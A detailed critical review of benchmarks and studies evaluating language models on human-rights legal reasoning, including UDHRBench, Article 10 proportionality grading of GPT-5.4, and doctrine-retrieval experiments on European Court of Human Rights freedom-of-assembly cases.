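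The answer key is also open to dispute. It places binding treaties above non-binding guidance, but the only criteria in the question are relevance and applicability. Suppose a list contained both Article 11 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty provision on living standards, and General Comment No. 15, a UN committee's guidance specifically on water. A model could reasonably judge the guidance more relevant and lose credit for it.

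Human-rights experts rated the questions, and 91% of their ratings were favourable for rule recall and 63% for ranking. Three of the nine scenarios received no ratings because reviewers dropped out. Thais and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking task goes only slightly beyond recall and doesn't adequately test reasoning about the facts of a case.

The remedy scores are even less reliable, so Gemini's lead in this column is weak evidence. A program converted each answer and a reference answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and counted the answer as correct if the two were similar enough. Two people rated 40 answers to set the threshold. Their agreement on which answers were good enough had a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with their combined verdict was 0.54 on the answers used to set the threshold,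 but only 0.12 on held-out answers.

The three larger models were right about the state's obligation only about half the time. The researchers worry that an error here will lead to errors on the rule and the remedy. But some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings, since reviewers said that some scenarios could involve several kinds of failure, and only 73% of the ratings for the issue questions were favourable.

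### Whether models recall law better than they apply it

Thais and colleagues say that studies consistently find models far more reliable at legal knowledge than at legal inference. They cite LEXam among their evidence, but its main results give each open answer a single mark and do not separate the two skills. In LegalBench, by contrast, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 all scored higher for applying rules correctly than for recalling them. GPT-4 scored 82.2 for correct application and 59.2 for recall.

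Neither benchmark fairly compares recalling a rule with applying it. Guha and colleagues tested recall with questions that require exact memory, such as the citation for a legal quotation, and tested application with short problems that have clear answers under a specified rule. HumRightsBench lists possible rules and asks which best fits the facts, so its "recall" question requires less memory and already involves some application. Its application task also has a strict pass mark. There may still be a gap between recall and application in difficult cases, but these scores don't establish it. A better experiment would use the same cases twice, once with the rule supplied and once without.

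### When weighing interests counts as an error

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger benchmark, with 1,124 questions covering the 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Half ask for a yes or no with a short justification, and the rest use scenarios, dilemmas and loaded premises to test whether a model still upholds rights under pressure. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected answers from four chatbots, including Fanar, a Qatari system. Two of the researchers then labelled each answer as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the Declaration, or as not applicable if the chatbot had refused or evaded the question.

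| Model | Aligned | Partially aligned | Misaligned | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 73.1% | 15.5% | 11.2% | 0.1% |
| Fanar 2 | 50.3% | 27% | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.8% | 15.5% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.4% | 12.5% | 42.1% | 0% |

The chatbots rarely rejected a right openly and more often reached the disputed conclusion by appealing to efficiency, risk or scientific neutrality. This is a serious fault on questions of slavery and torture, for which the law permits no justification. ChatGPT, for example, accepted medical experiments on a death-row prisoner who had volunteered. The researchers labelled the answer misaligned because they hold that consent has no legal force in that situation.

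The label "misaligned" is much harder to defend for most other rights. It covers reasoning that justifies violations by putting security, efficiency or social order above rights, but the proportionality test has to determine whether a restriction is a violation. Article 29 of the Declaration allows legal limits on rights to protect other people's rights, public order and the general welfare. Grok and Gemini supported detaining someone who had made credible public death threats, with judicial oversight, and the researchers marked both as misaligned. Yet Article 9 forbids only arbitrary detention, and the European Convention expressly allows detention in some circumstances to prevent an offence. A good answer would have addressed how imminent the danger was and whether a milder measure would be enough.

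The same difficulty arises with Grok's support for seizing an indigenous burial ground to build a hospital for 50,000 people. The answer may well be wrong, but showing why would require asking whether the hospital could be built elsewhere and how serious the loss would be. Raad and colleagues point out that their questions are a stress test, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. They also don't measure how well a model distinguishes justified restrictions from unjustified ones, since a chatbot that rejected every restriction would score very well.

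The two researchers who labelled the answers had also written the questions. They agreed on 82% of a sample of 270 answers, which shows that they applied their standard consistently but not that other human-rights lawyers would share it. Grader models reproduced the clear labels well, and the best reached a weighted F1 score of about 0.90. That comparison excluded partially aligned answers. When the researchers had the graders classify 711 of these borderline answers as aligned or misaligned, GPT-4o-mini labelled 62% misaligned, while Fanar labelled 91% aligned. Contested proportionality cases probably resemble the borderline answers more than the clear ones.

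### Recognising a proportionality argument

One dataset deals directly with proportionality. In *Classifying proportionality* (Lüders and Stohlmann, 2024), annotators with legal training went through 300 decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, marked every sentence that belonged to a proportionality test, and recorded whether it concerned the legitimate aim, suitability, necessity or balancing. Experts settled disagreements. Only 60 of the decisions contained such a test, and these tests made up 11.7% of the sentences in which the court discussed the merits.

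Lüders and Stohlmann then trained models to find the sentences that belonged to a proportionality test. The best one combined a German version of BERT, an early language model, with layers that let it use the surrounding sentences. Its accuracy was 0.905, not far above the 0.872 that a model would get by labelling every sentence as not part of a test. It found fewer than half of the relevant sentences (a recall of 0.478), and about 71% of those it flagged were correct. In every 1,000 sentences, it would find roughly 61 of the 128 relevant ones and wrongly flag about 25 others.

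Even perfect accuracy would show only that a program could recognise the argument. One of the decisions concerned a state law that allowed only people with certain qualifications to submit building plans. The court called the requirement "suitable and necessary" and said it could see no less burdensome rule that would achieve the same aims. A program can label these sentences from their wording and position, and the label would be the same even if the court had overlooked an obvious alternative. To make the argument, the program would have to identify alternatives, such as stricter checks by the building authority, and judge whether they would work equally well.

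The researchers say they did not distinguish between invoking the test and applying it to the facts. Their program also merged the four steps into a single category, so it did not have to distinguish necessity from balancing. The original labels could support a more informative experiment. In the last round of annotation, annotators agreed more on necessity than on any other step (kappa 0.81), so researchers could at least check reliably whether a model's judgment addresses milder measures.

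### The share that tests necessity or balancing

None of LegalBench's 162 tasks concerns proportionality, and Guha and colleagues deliberately left out questions that reasonable lawyers may answer differently. In LEXam, 11 of the 2,541 open test questions (0.4%) come from the course on international human rights. Courses on constitutional law and policing may include other relevant questions, but Fan and colleagues do not report a separate score for proportionality. HumRightsBench has no question on whether a restriction was necessary, and Thais and colleagues list proportionality among the subjects underrepresented in legal evaluation.

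Almost none of the scored answers are therefore known to require a finding on necessity or balancing and to earn credit for getting it right. A model with a high LEXam score probably knows that a ban must be the least restrictive effective measure. Lawyers would need to grade its full assessment to find out whether it would notice that limits on route and time make the city's ban unnecessary.

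## Expert grading of each step in freedom-of-expression cases

Judging how well a model argues each step of the proportionality test requires reading its full answers. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students read the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and compared its arguments with the European Court of Human Rights' reasoning in the same cases.

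### Thirty judgments and three prompts

The researchers, from the University of Copenhagen, collected 30 Article 10 judgments the court had published from April 2025 onwards. They chose recent cases because they had found in early experiments that models memorise well-known ones. For each case, they gave GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026, the facts and relevant national law as presented in the judgment, about 5,000 words on average. They left out the parties' arguments and the court's reasoning. They also gave the model the application numbers of the precedents the court had cited, rather than using retrieval, which might have found the wrong texts. The model had to write up to 1,000 words under headings, cite facts by paragraph number, and predict whether the court had found a violation.

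The researchers tried three prompts. The plain prompt only instructed the model to assess the facts by the court's standards. The expert prompt added a legal expert's list of four steps: interference, lawfulness, legitimate aim and necessity. It also included rules for when to stop. For example, if the interference had no basis in national law, the model was to predict a violation and skip the remaining steps. With the guide prompt, GPT-5.4 read the court's official guide to Article 10, derived its own strategy from it, and applied that strategy to the case.

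The expert prompt, as Raina and colleagues printed it, contains a mistake. Its last step is to predict a violation if the interference *can* be defended as necessary, and no violation if it can't, which is backwards. In the one case where they print full answers to this prompt and the verdict can be compared with the reasoning, GPT-5.4 found the interference unnecessary and predicted a violation, as the law requires. Either the printed prompt differs from the one they used, or the model silently disregarded the wrong instruction and applied what it had already learned about Article 10.

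The three students were in the later years of their degrees, had extensive training in the court's case law and worked under an expert's supervision. They graded 22 of the 30 cases. For each case, they saw the facts, the court's assessment and the answers to two of the three prompts side by side. They marked each step as present or absent and scored it from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness compared with the court's assessment, or 0 if it was absent. They also scored the whole answer for conciseness. Three grader models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) applied the same scheme. Their prompt described the answers as the work of law students.

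### High marks and baseline accuracy

| Prompt | Steps present (students) | Comprehensiveness (students) | Comprehensiveness (grader models) | Conciseness (students) | Accuracy of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96% | 3.95 | 3.61 | 3.87 | 0.82 |
| Expert | 100% | 4.45 | 4.13 | 4.38 | 0.77 |
| Guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.00 | 4.10 | 0.77 |
| Always "violation" | – | – | – | – | 0.77 |

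GPT-5.4 covered nearly all the steps of the test even with the plain prompt, so it could evidently produce the test's structure without being given it. The expert's list raised its comprehensiveness score by half a point and made its answers shorter. Some of that gain may come from the marking scheme, which used the same four steps as the expert prompt. It is easier to give full marks to an answer with one paragraph for each step than to one that spreads the same points over six headings.

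The better answers did not come with better predictions. The court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases. With the expert and guide prompts, GPT-5.4 predicted 17 outcomes correctly, as many as a program that always answers "violation", and with the plain prompt it predicted 18. The test is too small to show much about how well the model predicts outcomes. Even a perfect model would have beaten that program on only five cases, and five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time.

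The choice of prompt had little effect on GPT-5.4's predictions. Any two prompts differed in correctness on at most one case, even though one prompt spelled out the steps and another left them to the model. This could be because the verdict came from something other than the written steps, or because GPT-5.4 applied the same test whether or not the prompt described it.

Raina and colleagues also found almost no correlation between an answer's quality and the correctness of its prediction (r = 0.08). Answers with the right prediction averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness, compared with 4.20 for the rest. With 60 graded answers, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.2 and 0.3, so a modest link may exist. But the students gave good marks even to answers that reached the opposite result from the court. They had the court's reasoning in front of them, which should have made them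 harder on those answers. A well-argued answer from GPT-5.4 is therefore little guarantee that the court would agree with it.

The researchers describe the model's analyses as "structurally complete but substantively shallow". The average marks hardly justify "shallow", since 4.45 out of 5 is good when measured against an international court's own assessment. The evidence for shallowness comes from the individual steps. The students found necessity the weakest in substance with all three prompts, while the grader models marked the legitimate-aim step more harshly with the plain and expert prompts. GPT-5.4 left out lawfulness more often than any other step. With the plain prompt, it was missing from about 10% of the answers according to the students and 18% according to the grader models.

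### A prisoner's internet printouts

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025) illustrates the weaknesses. The applicant was serving a sentence for belonging to an organisation that the Turkish authorities classify as terrorist. In December 2018 his wife posted him 61 pages printed from the internet, which he said contained physiotherapy exercises and material for a course in real-estate management. The prison withheld them without examining their content, citing an earlier decision about the general risks of internet printouts. In April 2025 the court held by four votes to three that withholding the pages did not violate Article 10. GPT-5.4 predicted a violation with all three prompts.

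In response to the expert prompt, the model wrote that the authorities had given generic and inconsistent reasons, which strongly suggested that the interference was "not lawful in the Convention sense". It then moved on to legitimate aim and necessity. Raina and colleagues object that the court always reaches a firm conclusion on lawfulness, and that a finding of unlawfulness should have ended the analysis with a violation.

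The criticism is fair but a little harsh. The expert's list required the model to stop only if the interference had no basis in national law, and GPT-5.4 had found "some formal basis". The three dissenting judges also had "serious doubts" about lawfulness and still discussed necessity. But they made clear that they were assuming for the sake of argument that the law allowed such a ban, and GPT-5.4 did the same in its answer to the guide prompt. In its answer to the expert prompt, it left that question open, so a reader can't tell whether the predicted violation rests on lawfulness or necessity.

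The majority had accepted that the restriction was lawful because the parties did not dispute it, but GPT-5.4's input did not include that fact. The doubts about lawfulness in its output were still reasonable. The dissenting judges pointed out that neither of the provisions the authorities relied on mentions printouts or photocopies. *Procedural and substantive deference* (Ní Chinnéide, 2025) adds that the parties' silence did not have to settle the matter. In *Günana and Others v. Turkey* (2018), the court ruled against a prison that had seized handwritten documents without a legal basis, although the applicants had not contested lawfulness.

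Raina and colleagues also fault the model for relying on a Turkish judge's ruling that the withholding was unlawful, which they say the Constitutional Court overturned. According to the Strasbourg judgment, that ruling concerned an earlier letter from the prisoner's sister, and it stood, so he received the letter. The Strasbourg court therefore rejected his complaint about the first letter as inadmissible and considered only the second. GPT-5.4 devoted much of its answers to the first letter, but its input contained no indication that the complaint about it had been rejected.

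GPT-5.4's treatment of necessity is harder to excuse. The majority accepted the restriction because checking large volumes of printouts could overwhelm prison staff. Printouts also don't go through the review that published books do, which makes it easier to smuggle in messages. GPT-5.4 objected that the prison had not assessed the documents individually, and in two answers it suggested milder measures, such as removing only the problematic pages. None of its answers addressed whether the prison had enough staff to do that for every prisoner. The answers to the plain and expert prompts scored only 2 out of 5 on this step.

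Raina and colleagues suggest that the court relied on tacit knowledge of what makes a prison workable, which the model lacks. But the reason was in the text that GPT-5.4 received. Paragraph 23 quotes the Turkish Constitutional Court's view that inspecting photocopies in the same way as publications would place "an unreasonable burden" on prisons and lower courts. None of the three answers cites this paragraph, and all three include the criticism that the Constitutional Court dismissed the case with a brief reference to earlier case law. That earlier case law is the judgment quoted in paragraph 23. The model missed the state's main argument, which is needed to properly decide whether a milder measure would have worked as well.

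The model's use of precedent was also poor. All three answers cite *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* to support the view that the authorities had to assess the material individually. But that judgment upheld a general ban, and the majority in *Tergek* cited it for nearly the opposite point, that a general measure can be more practical than case-by-case examination. The study's automatic citation check covered only references to the facts, so it could not detect this.

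### When the court's answer is not final

The majority's reasoning is open to serious criticism. The dissenting judges objected that the ban covered all prisoners and all printouts, with no exception for health or education. Ní Chinnéide doubts that printed exercise diagrams are harder to check than hand-drawn copies, which the prison would presumably have let through. She also thinks the prison could have limited the ban to high-risk prisoners. Völkerrechtsblog's *Blanket Bans behind Bars* (2025) and Verfassungsblog's *Behind Bars, Beyond Rights* (2025) also criticise the judgment.

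A panel of judges referred the case to the Grand Chamber on 15 September 2025, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Referral of Tergek v. Türkiye to the Grand Chamber* (2025). The Court held a new hearing on 4 March 2026 and still listed the case as pending afterwards. A Chamber judgment becomes final only if the parties do not seek a referral or the panel refuses one, so the judgment in this case never became final. The study nevertheless counts GPT-5.4's prediction as an error and grades its argument against the majority's reasoning. The model's prediction differed from the view of four of the seven judges, which is weak evidence against it. Its failure to mention the burden on prison staff is a fault however the case ends, because a lawyer who wanted the prisoner to win would still have to answer that argument.

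### Faults that recur across the cases

Raina and colleagues report five faults that recurred in the answers, without counting how often each occurred:

- vague conclusions on points where the court is firm;
- too much reliance on the findings of national courts;
- a shallow necessity analysis that misses the court's practical considerations;
- a tendency to predict a violation;
- references to too many factual paragraphs.

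They consider the first three the most serious. The fourth could matter just as much in practice, because a model that leans towards finding a violation will misjudge the minority of restrictions that are justified. GPT-4o also leaned towards finding violations in Fernandes's forecasts, but it received only the applicant's side. GPT-5.4 received the court's summary of the facts, so one-sided input is a less likely explanation here.

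The last fault is minor. GPT-5.4 cited about 21 factual paragraphs per case, compared with the court's 13. It never invented a paragraph number, and it found more than 80% of the paragraphs in its input that the court had relied on. One of those it missed was paragraph 23 in *Tergek*.

### Whether the students agreed with each other

The students disagreed about whether a step was present in only 11 of 240 instances. Yet their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just 0.14. The formula is

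κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raina and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the lack of variation in the marks. The students marked about 98% of the steps as present, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 96.5% of the time. Pairs of students agreed about 97% of the time, so kappa was low because it measures only agreement beyond chance.

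The explanation is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't make the marks more informative. This measure is meant to catch missing steps, and the published averages imply that the students gave only 13 "absent" marks out of 720. These marks were spread over 11 instances, all disputed, so the three students never unanimously marked a step as missing. The averages also imply that seven of the 13 marks concerned lawfulness and six concerned necessity, so the claim that GPT-5.4 skips lawfulness most often depends mainly on the grader models.

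For comprehensiveness, the students' chance-corrected agreement was 0.09, though 87% of their marks were within one point of each other. Raina and colleagues again point to the narrow range of marks. But when most marks are 4 or 5, graders will usually be within a point of each other whatever they think of the answer, so the 87% is weak evidence of agreement. The students' ranking of the prompts is better supported. All three ranked the expert prompt first, the guide prompt second and the plain prompt last, and three random rankings would match only once in 36 times. The data are good enough to compare prompts on average, but an individual mark may depend as much on the student who gave it as on the answer.

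### Whether grader models can replace them

The grader models produced the same ranking of prompts. They also agreed with each other on comprehensiveness much more than the students did (0.41 compared with 0.09). But their marks correlated only weakly with the students' average: 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that grader models are reliable but not valid, meaning their marks are consistent but don't measure what human graders measure.

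The second part of that conclusion goes further than the data allow, because the students' average is itself a noisy standard. If two students' marks correlate at about 0.09, the average of three students has a reliability of

(3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

and even a perfect grader could be expected to correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. This is a rough estimate, since it treats the agreement coefficient as a correlation, but it makes GPT-5.5's 0.33 look much better. The weak correlations may mean that the grader models share a bias, or that the students' marks contain too much noise for anyone to match. Distinguishing the two would take experienced human-rights lawyers who agree with each other more than the students did.

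Other results give little reason to trust grader models on their own. They matched 96% to 98% of the students' marks for whether a step was present, but a program that marked every step as present would have done about as well. On conciseness, the models agreed with each other no better than the students did (0.08 for the models and 0.11 for the students), and DeepSeek V4 Pro was much more lenient than Claude Opus 4.7. It is also unclear whether the human graders or the models were stricter overall. The workshop abstract of *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* describes the human graders as stricter, but in the full paper they are slightly more generous on comprehensiveness.

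This matters for research that doesn't use human graders. Engel and Kruse had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 write legal commentaries on freedom of assembly under the Convention. Using standard text metrics and a grader model, without human annotation, they found the commentaries on par with the court's own guide. The finding may be right, but their evaluation doesn't show whether a specialist would have graded the commentaries the same way.

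### Limits of the test

The study tested only one model, GPT-5.4, on one right, Article 10, and the students were not yet practising lawyers. Contamination is also possible, because about half of the cases could be in the model's training data, which runs to 31 August 2025. The *Tergek* judgment and several commentaries on it appeared before that date, but GPT-5.4 predicted the wrong outcome in that case three times, so it was probably not recalling the result.

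The missing arguments may have lowered the model's marks. In its assessment of *Tergek*, the court referred to ten earlier paragraphs of the judgment, six of which set out government submissions that the model never saw. In them, the government argued, among other things, that the printouts might carry messages between members of the organisation. A student who reads the court's reply to an argument will naturally mark down an answer that omits that argument, even if the model could not have known that a party had raised it.

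The students also graded only the final text. Before answering, GPT-5.4 generates intermediate reasoning that OpenAI does not disclose. In this study, that reasoning averaged about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (word fragments), compared with 960 to 1,340 for the answer. OpenAI sometimes provides a summary of the reasoning, but for the plain prompt it was empty half the time. The marks therefore measure the argument GPT-5.4 presented, not whether that argument produced its verdict.

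## Experiments that give models the court's doctrine

In the Article 10 study, an expert's list of steps improved GPT-5.4's arguments but not its predictions. A lawyer would bring far more to a case than a list of steps. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested six levels of help, from none to a prepared outline with precedents attached to each question.

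The experiment takes up an old dispute over whether legal doctrine, the tests and principles that courts have developed for applying a legal text, determines how judges decide. Formalists think it does, but legal realists disagree. Judges in Shenzhen, China, already use language models to draft decisions. The three researchers wanted to know whether requiring models to reason in doctrinal terms would protect such drafts against bias and against manipulation by the parties. They measured this indirectly, by how closely the models' verdicts and reasons matched those of the European Court of Human Rights.

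### Thirteen cases on freedom of assembly

The test set was 13 Article 11 cases that the court decided after the training data of two models ended. The paper gives these dates as July 2023 for DeepSeek-R1 and October 2023 for GPT-4o. The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, whose training data runs to September 2024 or January 2025 and may include some of the outcomes. They counted GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort as two models, making seven in all.

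Each model received the registry's short summary of the case, the kind of text the forecasting studies used. In the paper's example, Turkish police turned water cannons on demonstrators who had not notified the authorities of their gathering, and one applicant fractured her hip. The model had to write a judgment in the court's voice, with its conclusion before its reasoning.

The researchers ran the evaluation three times. Their statistical tables list 4,914 observations, apparently because each answer appears once for each of three grader models in each run. But there are only 13 cases, and nearly all the accuracy figures are multiples of one thirteenth, so the repetitions added little information. The researchers allow for this by also calculating margins of error that treat all observations of a case as one cluster.

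### Six levels of help

1. Facts only: the model sees the case summary and nothing else.
2. Test stated: the prompt adds a short description of Article 11 doctrine and 16 questions to consider.
3. Similarity retrieval: the prompt adds passages from the court's 2025 guide to Article 11 that resemble the case summary.
4. Graph retrieval: the prompt adds material that a program finds by following links in a map of the doctrine.
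5. Side by side: the prompt contains both kinds of retrieved material in separate sections.
6. Merged: GPT-5 first combines both kinds into a single outline of the case.

For similarity retrieval, the researchers cut the guide into blocks of three paragraphs. A program converted each block, and the case summary, into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and ranked the blocks by how close they were to the summary. A second ranking counted shared keywords. The program then combined the two:

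score = 1 / (60 + rank by meaning) + 1 / (60 + rank by keywords)

A block that comes third in both rankings scores 2/63, or 0.0317, slightly more than a block that comes first in one and tenth in the other, which scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307. Another model then compared the 30 best blocks with the summary more closely, and up to 20 of them went into the prompt. For the city that banned demonstrations for three months, this search would probably find the guide's passages on general bans, because the wording is similar. But the search doesn't factor in which step of the test a passage belongs to.

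The graph that stores this information has four stages (whether Article 11 applies, interference, justification and consequences), which divide into 18 elements such as foreseeability, public safety and necessity. Each element has its own question, and a language model linked the elements to cases, legal questions and example facts from the guide. For a new case, a model picks three to seven starting points in the graph, and the program collects everything within five links of them. A model then discards irrelevant items and adds summaries of the cited judgments from its own knowledge.

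The merged condition gives GPT-5, at high effort, three further prompts. In response to the first, GPT-5 lists the questions the case raises. With the second, it attaches quotations and precedents to each question. With the third, it marks each element as critical, important or routine and names the "decisive questions". For the city's ban, these might include whether the council had considered limits on route and time. The prompts instruct GPT-5 not to suggest answers. The model under test then receives the outline, with instructions to answer every question and cite precedents by paragraph.

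### Large average gains, with exceptions

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the court's.

| Model | Facts only | Test stated | Similarity | Graph | Side by side | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.1 | 77.0 | 100 | 87.2 | 100 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 76.9 | 100 | 92.3 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 76.9 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 100 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 84.7 | 92.4 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 76.9 | 100 |
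| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 92.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.2 | 84.7 | 100 | 92.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5 | 39.3 | 46.1 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 84.6 |
| Average | 72.9 | 74.9 | 80.2 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 95.6 |

Stating the test raised average accuracy by 2.0 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The other conditions produced significant gains of 7.3 points for similarity retrieval, 14.3 for the graph, 17.2 for both side by side and 22.7 for the merged outline.

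The averages hide large differences between models. At high effort, GPT-5 got 11 of the 13 cases right from the facts alone but only 7 with similarity retrieval. Gemini 3 Pro got only 5 right from the facts alone, no better than guessing, although it was one of the newest models tested. Some of its errors may have been defensible on such short summaries. Engel and colleagues had a grader model assess whether each differing verdict was defensible, but they don't report the results.

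The paper also doesn't report how many of the 13 cases ended in a violation, so the majority baseline is unknown. If ten did, a program that always answered "violation" would score 76.9%, more than the models averaged from the facts alone. The published figures are compatible with all 13 being violations. In that case, "accuracy" would be the share of answers that found a violation, and retrieval might have raised it only by making models more likely to find one.

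### Why stating the test made little difference

Engel and colleagues conclude that doctrine has a "strong guiding effect" on models. But they also wrote that if doctrine only rationalises decisions that judges reach on other grounds, access to it should make little difference to accuracy or to the quality of the reasoning. Stating the test changed accuracy by 2.0 points and the reasoning score by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

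The models already had doctrine to draw on in the facts-only condition, so this result doesn't prove the realists right. They had learned the test in training, and GPT-5.4 covered nearly every step of Article 10 unprompted. The case summaries can also contain the court's questions to the parties. One of the four questions in the printed example is whether there was an interference and, if so, whether it was "prescribed by law and necessary", so the facts-only prompt already named most of the test.

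The added description also has only two sentences on necessity, the test on which the court decides most cases. They state that the measure must "on balance" be necessary and that the state has some margin of appreciation, but they don't mention milder measures. Of the 16 questions, seven concern the permitted aims and only one concerns necessity. A fuller statement might have helped more. With so few cases, the prompt's true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of 5 points and a gain of 9.

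The retrieval conditions instead supplied the court's decisions in similar disputes. The results therefore better support the claim that relevant case law brings models closer to the court than the claim that a duty to reason in doctrinal terms constrains them. The experiment could not test such a duty, because the prompts required a reasoned judgment in all six conditions. In addition, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their verdicts before their arguments. Language models write text from beginning to end, and these two ran without a separate reasoning phase, so their arguments can't have produced their verdicts.

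The researchers preregistered only four conditions. They added the stated test and the merged outline later, so the null result and the largest gain both come from the added conditions.

### Whether the added text gave away the outcomes

The guide could have contained the answers to some test cases. The researchers used a 2025 edition, and the test cases date from after October 2023. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 11* page lists judgments as recent as January 2025 among those selected for updating the guide. Engel and colleagues neither name nor date the 13 cases, and they don't report removing them from the guide. If the guide does discuss a test case, a search using the facts of that case would probably find the passage.

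The results are mixed on whether the retrieved passages contained the answers. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which could not have learned the outcomes in training, both got all 13 cases right with similarity retrieval, as one would expect if they did. But the search depends only on the case summary, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro should have received the same passages, and they got about half the cases wrong. The passages are therefore unlikely to have plainly stated most of the outcomes. They could still have revealed a few, which could be enough to explain GPT-4o's gain of three cases.

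The other retrieval conditions could also leak the outcomes of test cases. In the graph condition, a model adds information from its training about the cited judgments, which could include a test case. The merged outlines come from GPT-5, whose training data extends 11 months beyond GPT-4o's. That data could include the outcome of any test case decided in those months, and the "decisive questions" GPT-5 selects could hint at the answer even though the prompts forbid predictions. The evidence that GPT-5's outlines leaked outcomes is weak, since GPT-5 missed two or three cases when it had only the facts, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse with the outline than with the guide's passages alone.

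The dates of the cases would show how much information about them could have been in GPT-5's training data. *The Judicial Mind of Large Language Models*, an earlier draft of the same paper, at one point lists Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models that predate all the cases. If that were right, GPT-5 would predate them too, because its training data ends earlier than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The later version no longer includes Gemini 2.5 Flash in that group.

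The researchers respond to the worry that the models simply remembered the judgments by arguing that models with near-perfect memory of the outcomes would have been near-perfect from the facts alone, so adding doctrine would have made no difference. This is a good answer, but it doesn't address leakage through the added text, which would itself produce differences between the conditions.

They also say that the effects were smaller, though still significant, for the two older models. But accuracy mostly improved more for the older models. Similarity retrieval raised the average accuracy of the older models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, by about 29 points, while the average for the newer models fell by about 2. Only the merged outline helped the newer models more than the older ones, and the difference was slight. Memory of the outcomes therefore can't explain the gains, but a leak from the guide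 could, because leaked outcomes would help most where a model had no other source for them.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 11 of the Convention* (2023) allows a simple check, because it was last updated on 31 August 2023, before the court decided any of the 13 cases. If similarity retrieval from that edition still raised GPT-4o's correct verdicts from 10 to 13, the guide's account of older cases would probably explain the improvement.

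### Better reasoning scores, but not always better verdicts

Grader models scored the reasoning on eight criteria, including depth, method, use of precedent and openness about sources, and no lawyers checked their marks. These marks made up 85% of an "answer score" between 0 and 1, and automatic comparisons of the texts supplied the rest. On average, the score rose from 0.64 with the facts alone to 0.78 with the merged outline. The largest improvements were in precedent and sources. The experiment's design partly explains this, because the merged prompt told models to cite precedents by paragraph and the graders were supposed to reward such citations.

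The paper's headline measure is a composite score. For the conditions with retrieval, it combines the answer score with how relevant the retrieved text was and how well the model used it. For the two conditions without retrieval, the composite is supposed to equal the answer score, but in the published tables it is only three-quarters of the answer score, as if those conditions had scored zero for retrieval. This exaggerates the benefit of retrieval. Similarity retrieval raised the composite by 0.146 but the answer score by only about 0.04.

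Across all conditions, a composite score 0.1 higher went with a 4.3 percentage point higher chance of a correct verdict. This link is weak, since a randomly chosen correct answer would score higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even this may overstate the link, because the retrieval conditions had both better verdicts and the advantage in scoring.

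With similarity retrieval, higher answer scores went with lower accuracy. GPT-5 at both effort levels and Gemini 3 Pro had the three highest answer scores and the three lowest accuracies. Engel and colleagues suggest that retrieved law compensates for weak reasoning and helps less when a model already reasons well. A simpler explanation is that graders had instructions not to penalise a model for disagreeing with the court, because the models knew less about each case than the judges did. This is a fair way to mark reasoning, but it lets a thorough, well-sourced judgment score highly while reaching the opposite result from the court.

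### Writing a commentary on Article 11

Engel and Kruse (2025), in *LLM as a Law Professor*, tested whether models know what the court has said about necessity, which is different from deciding whether a measure is necessary. They had models write legal commentaries, which lawyers in German-speaking countries use to look up how courts have interpreted each part of a law. Of the 1,198 Article 11 cases they downloaded from the court's database, 691 dealt with freedom of assembly. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, each read these judgments, recorded which paragraphs concerned which element of the doctrine, and then summarised the paragraphs for one element at a time. The researchers supplied the list of elements, so the models didn't have to work out the doctrine's structure themselves.

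The resulting commentaries are far more comprehensive than the court's own guide. Gemini's cites 579 different cases, while the guide cites 118. The finding that the commentaries are on par with the guide comes from grading by Claude Sonnet 4, which rated the guide slightly higher on legal precision. The guide was clearly better at avoiding redundant citations. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the grader was instructed to treat more sections and more detail as better when judging completeness. A practising lawyer might prefer the guide's selection of leading cases.

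Engel and Kruse also tested whether the texts helped a model decide cases. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the facts of a case and the five most similar sections of one commentary or of the guide. On 18 Strasbourg cases, Claude was right 88% of the time without the texts, and none of them improved on that. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized the outcomes.

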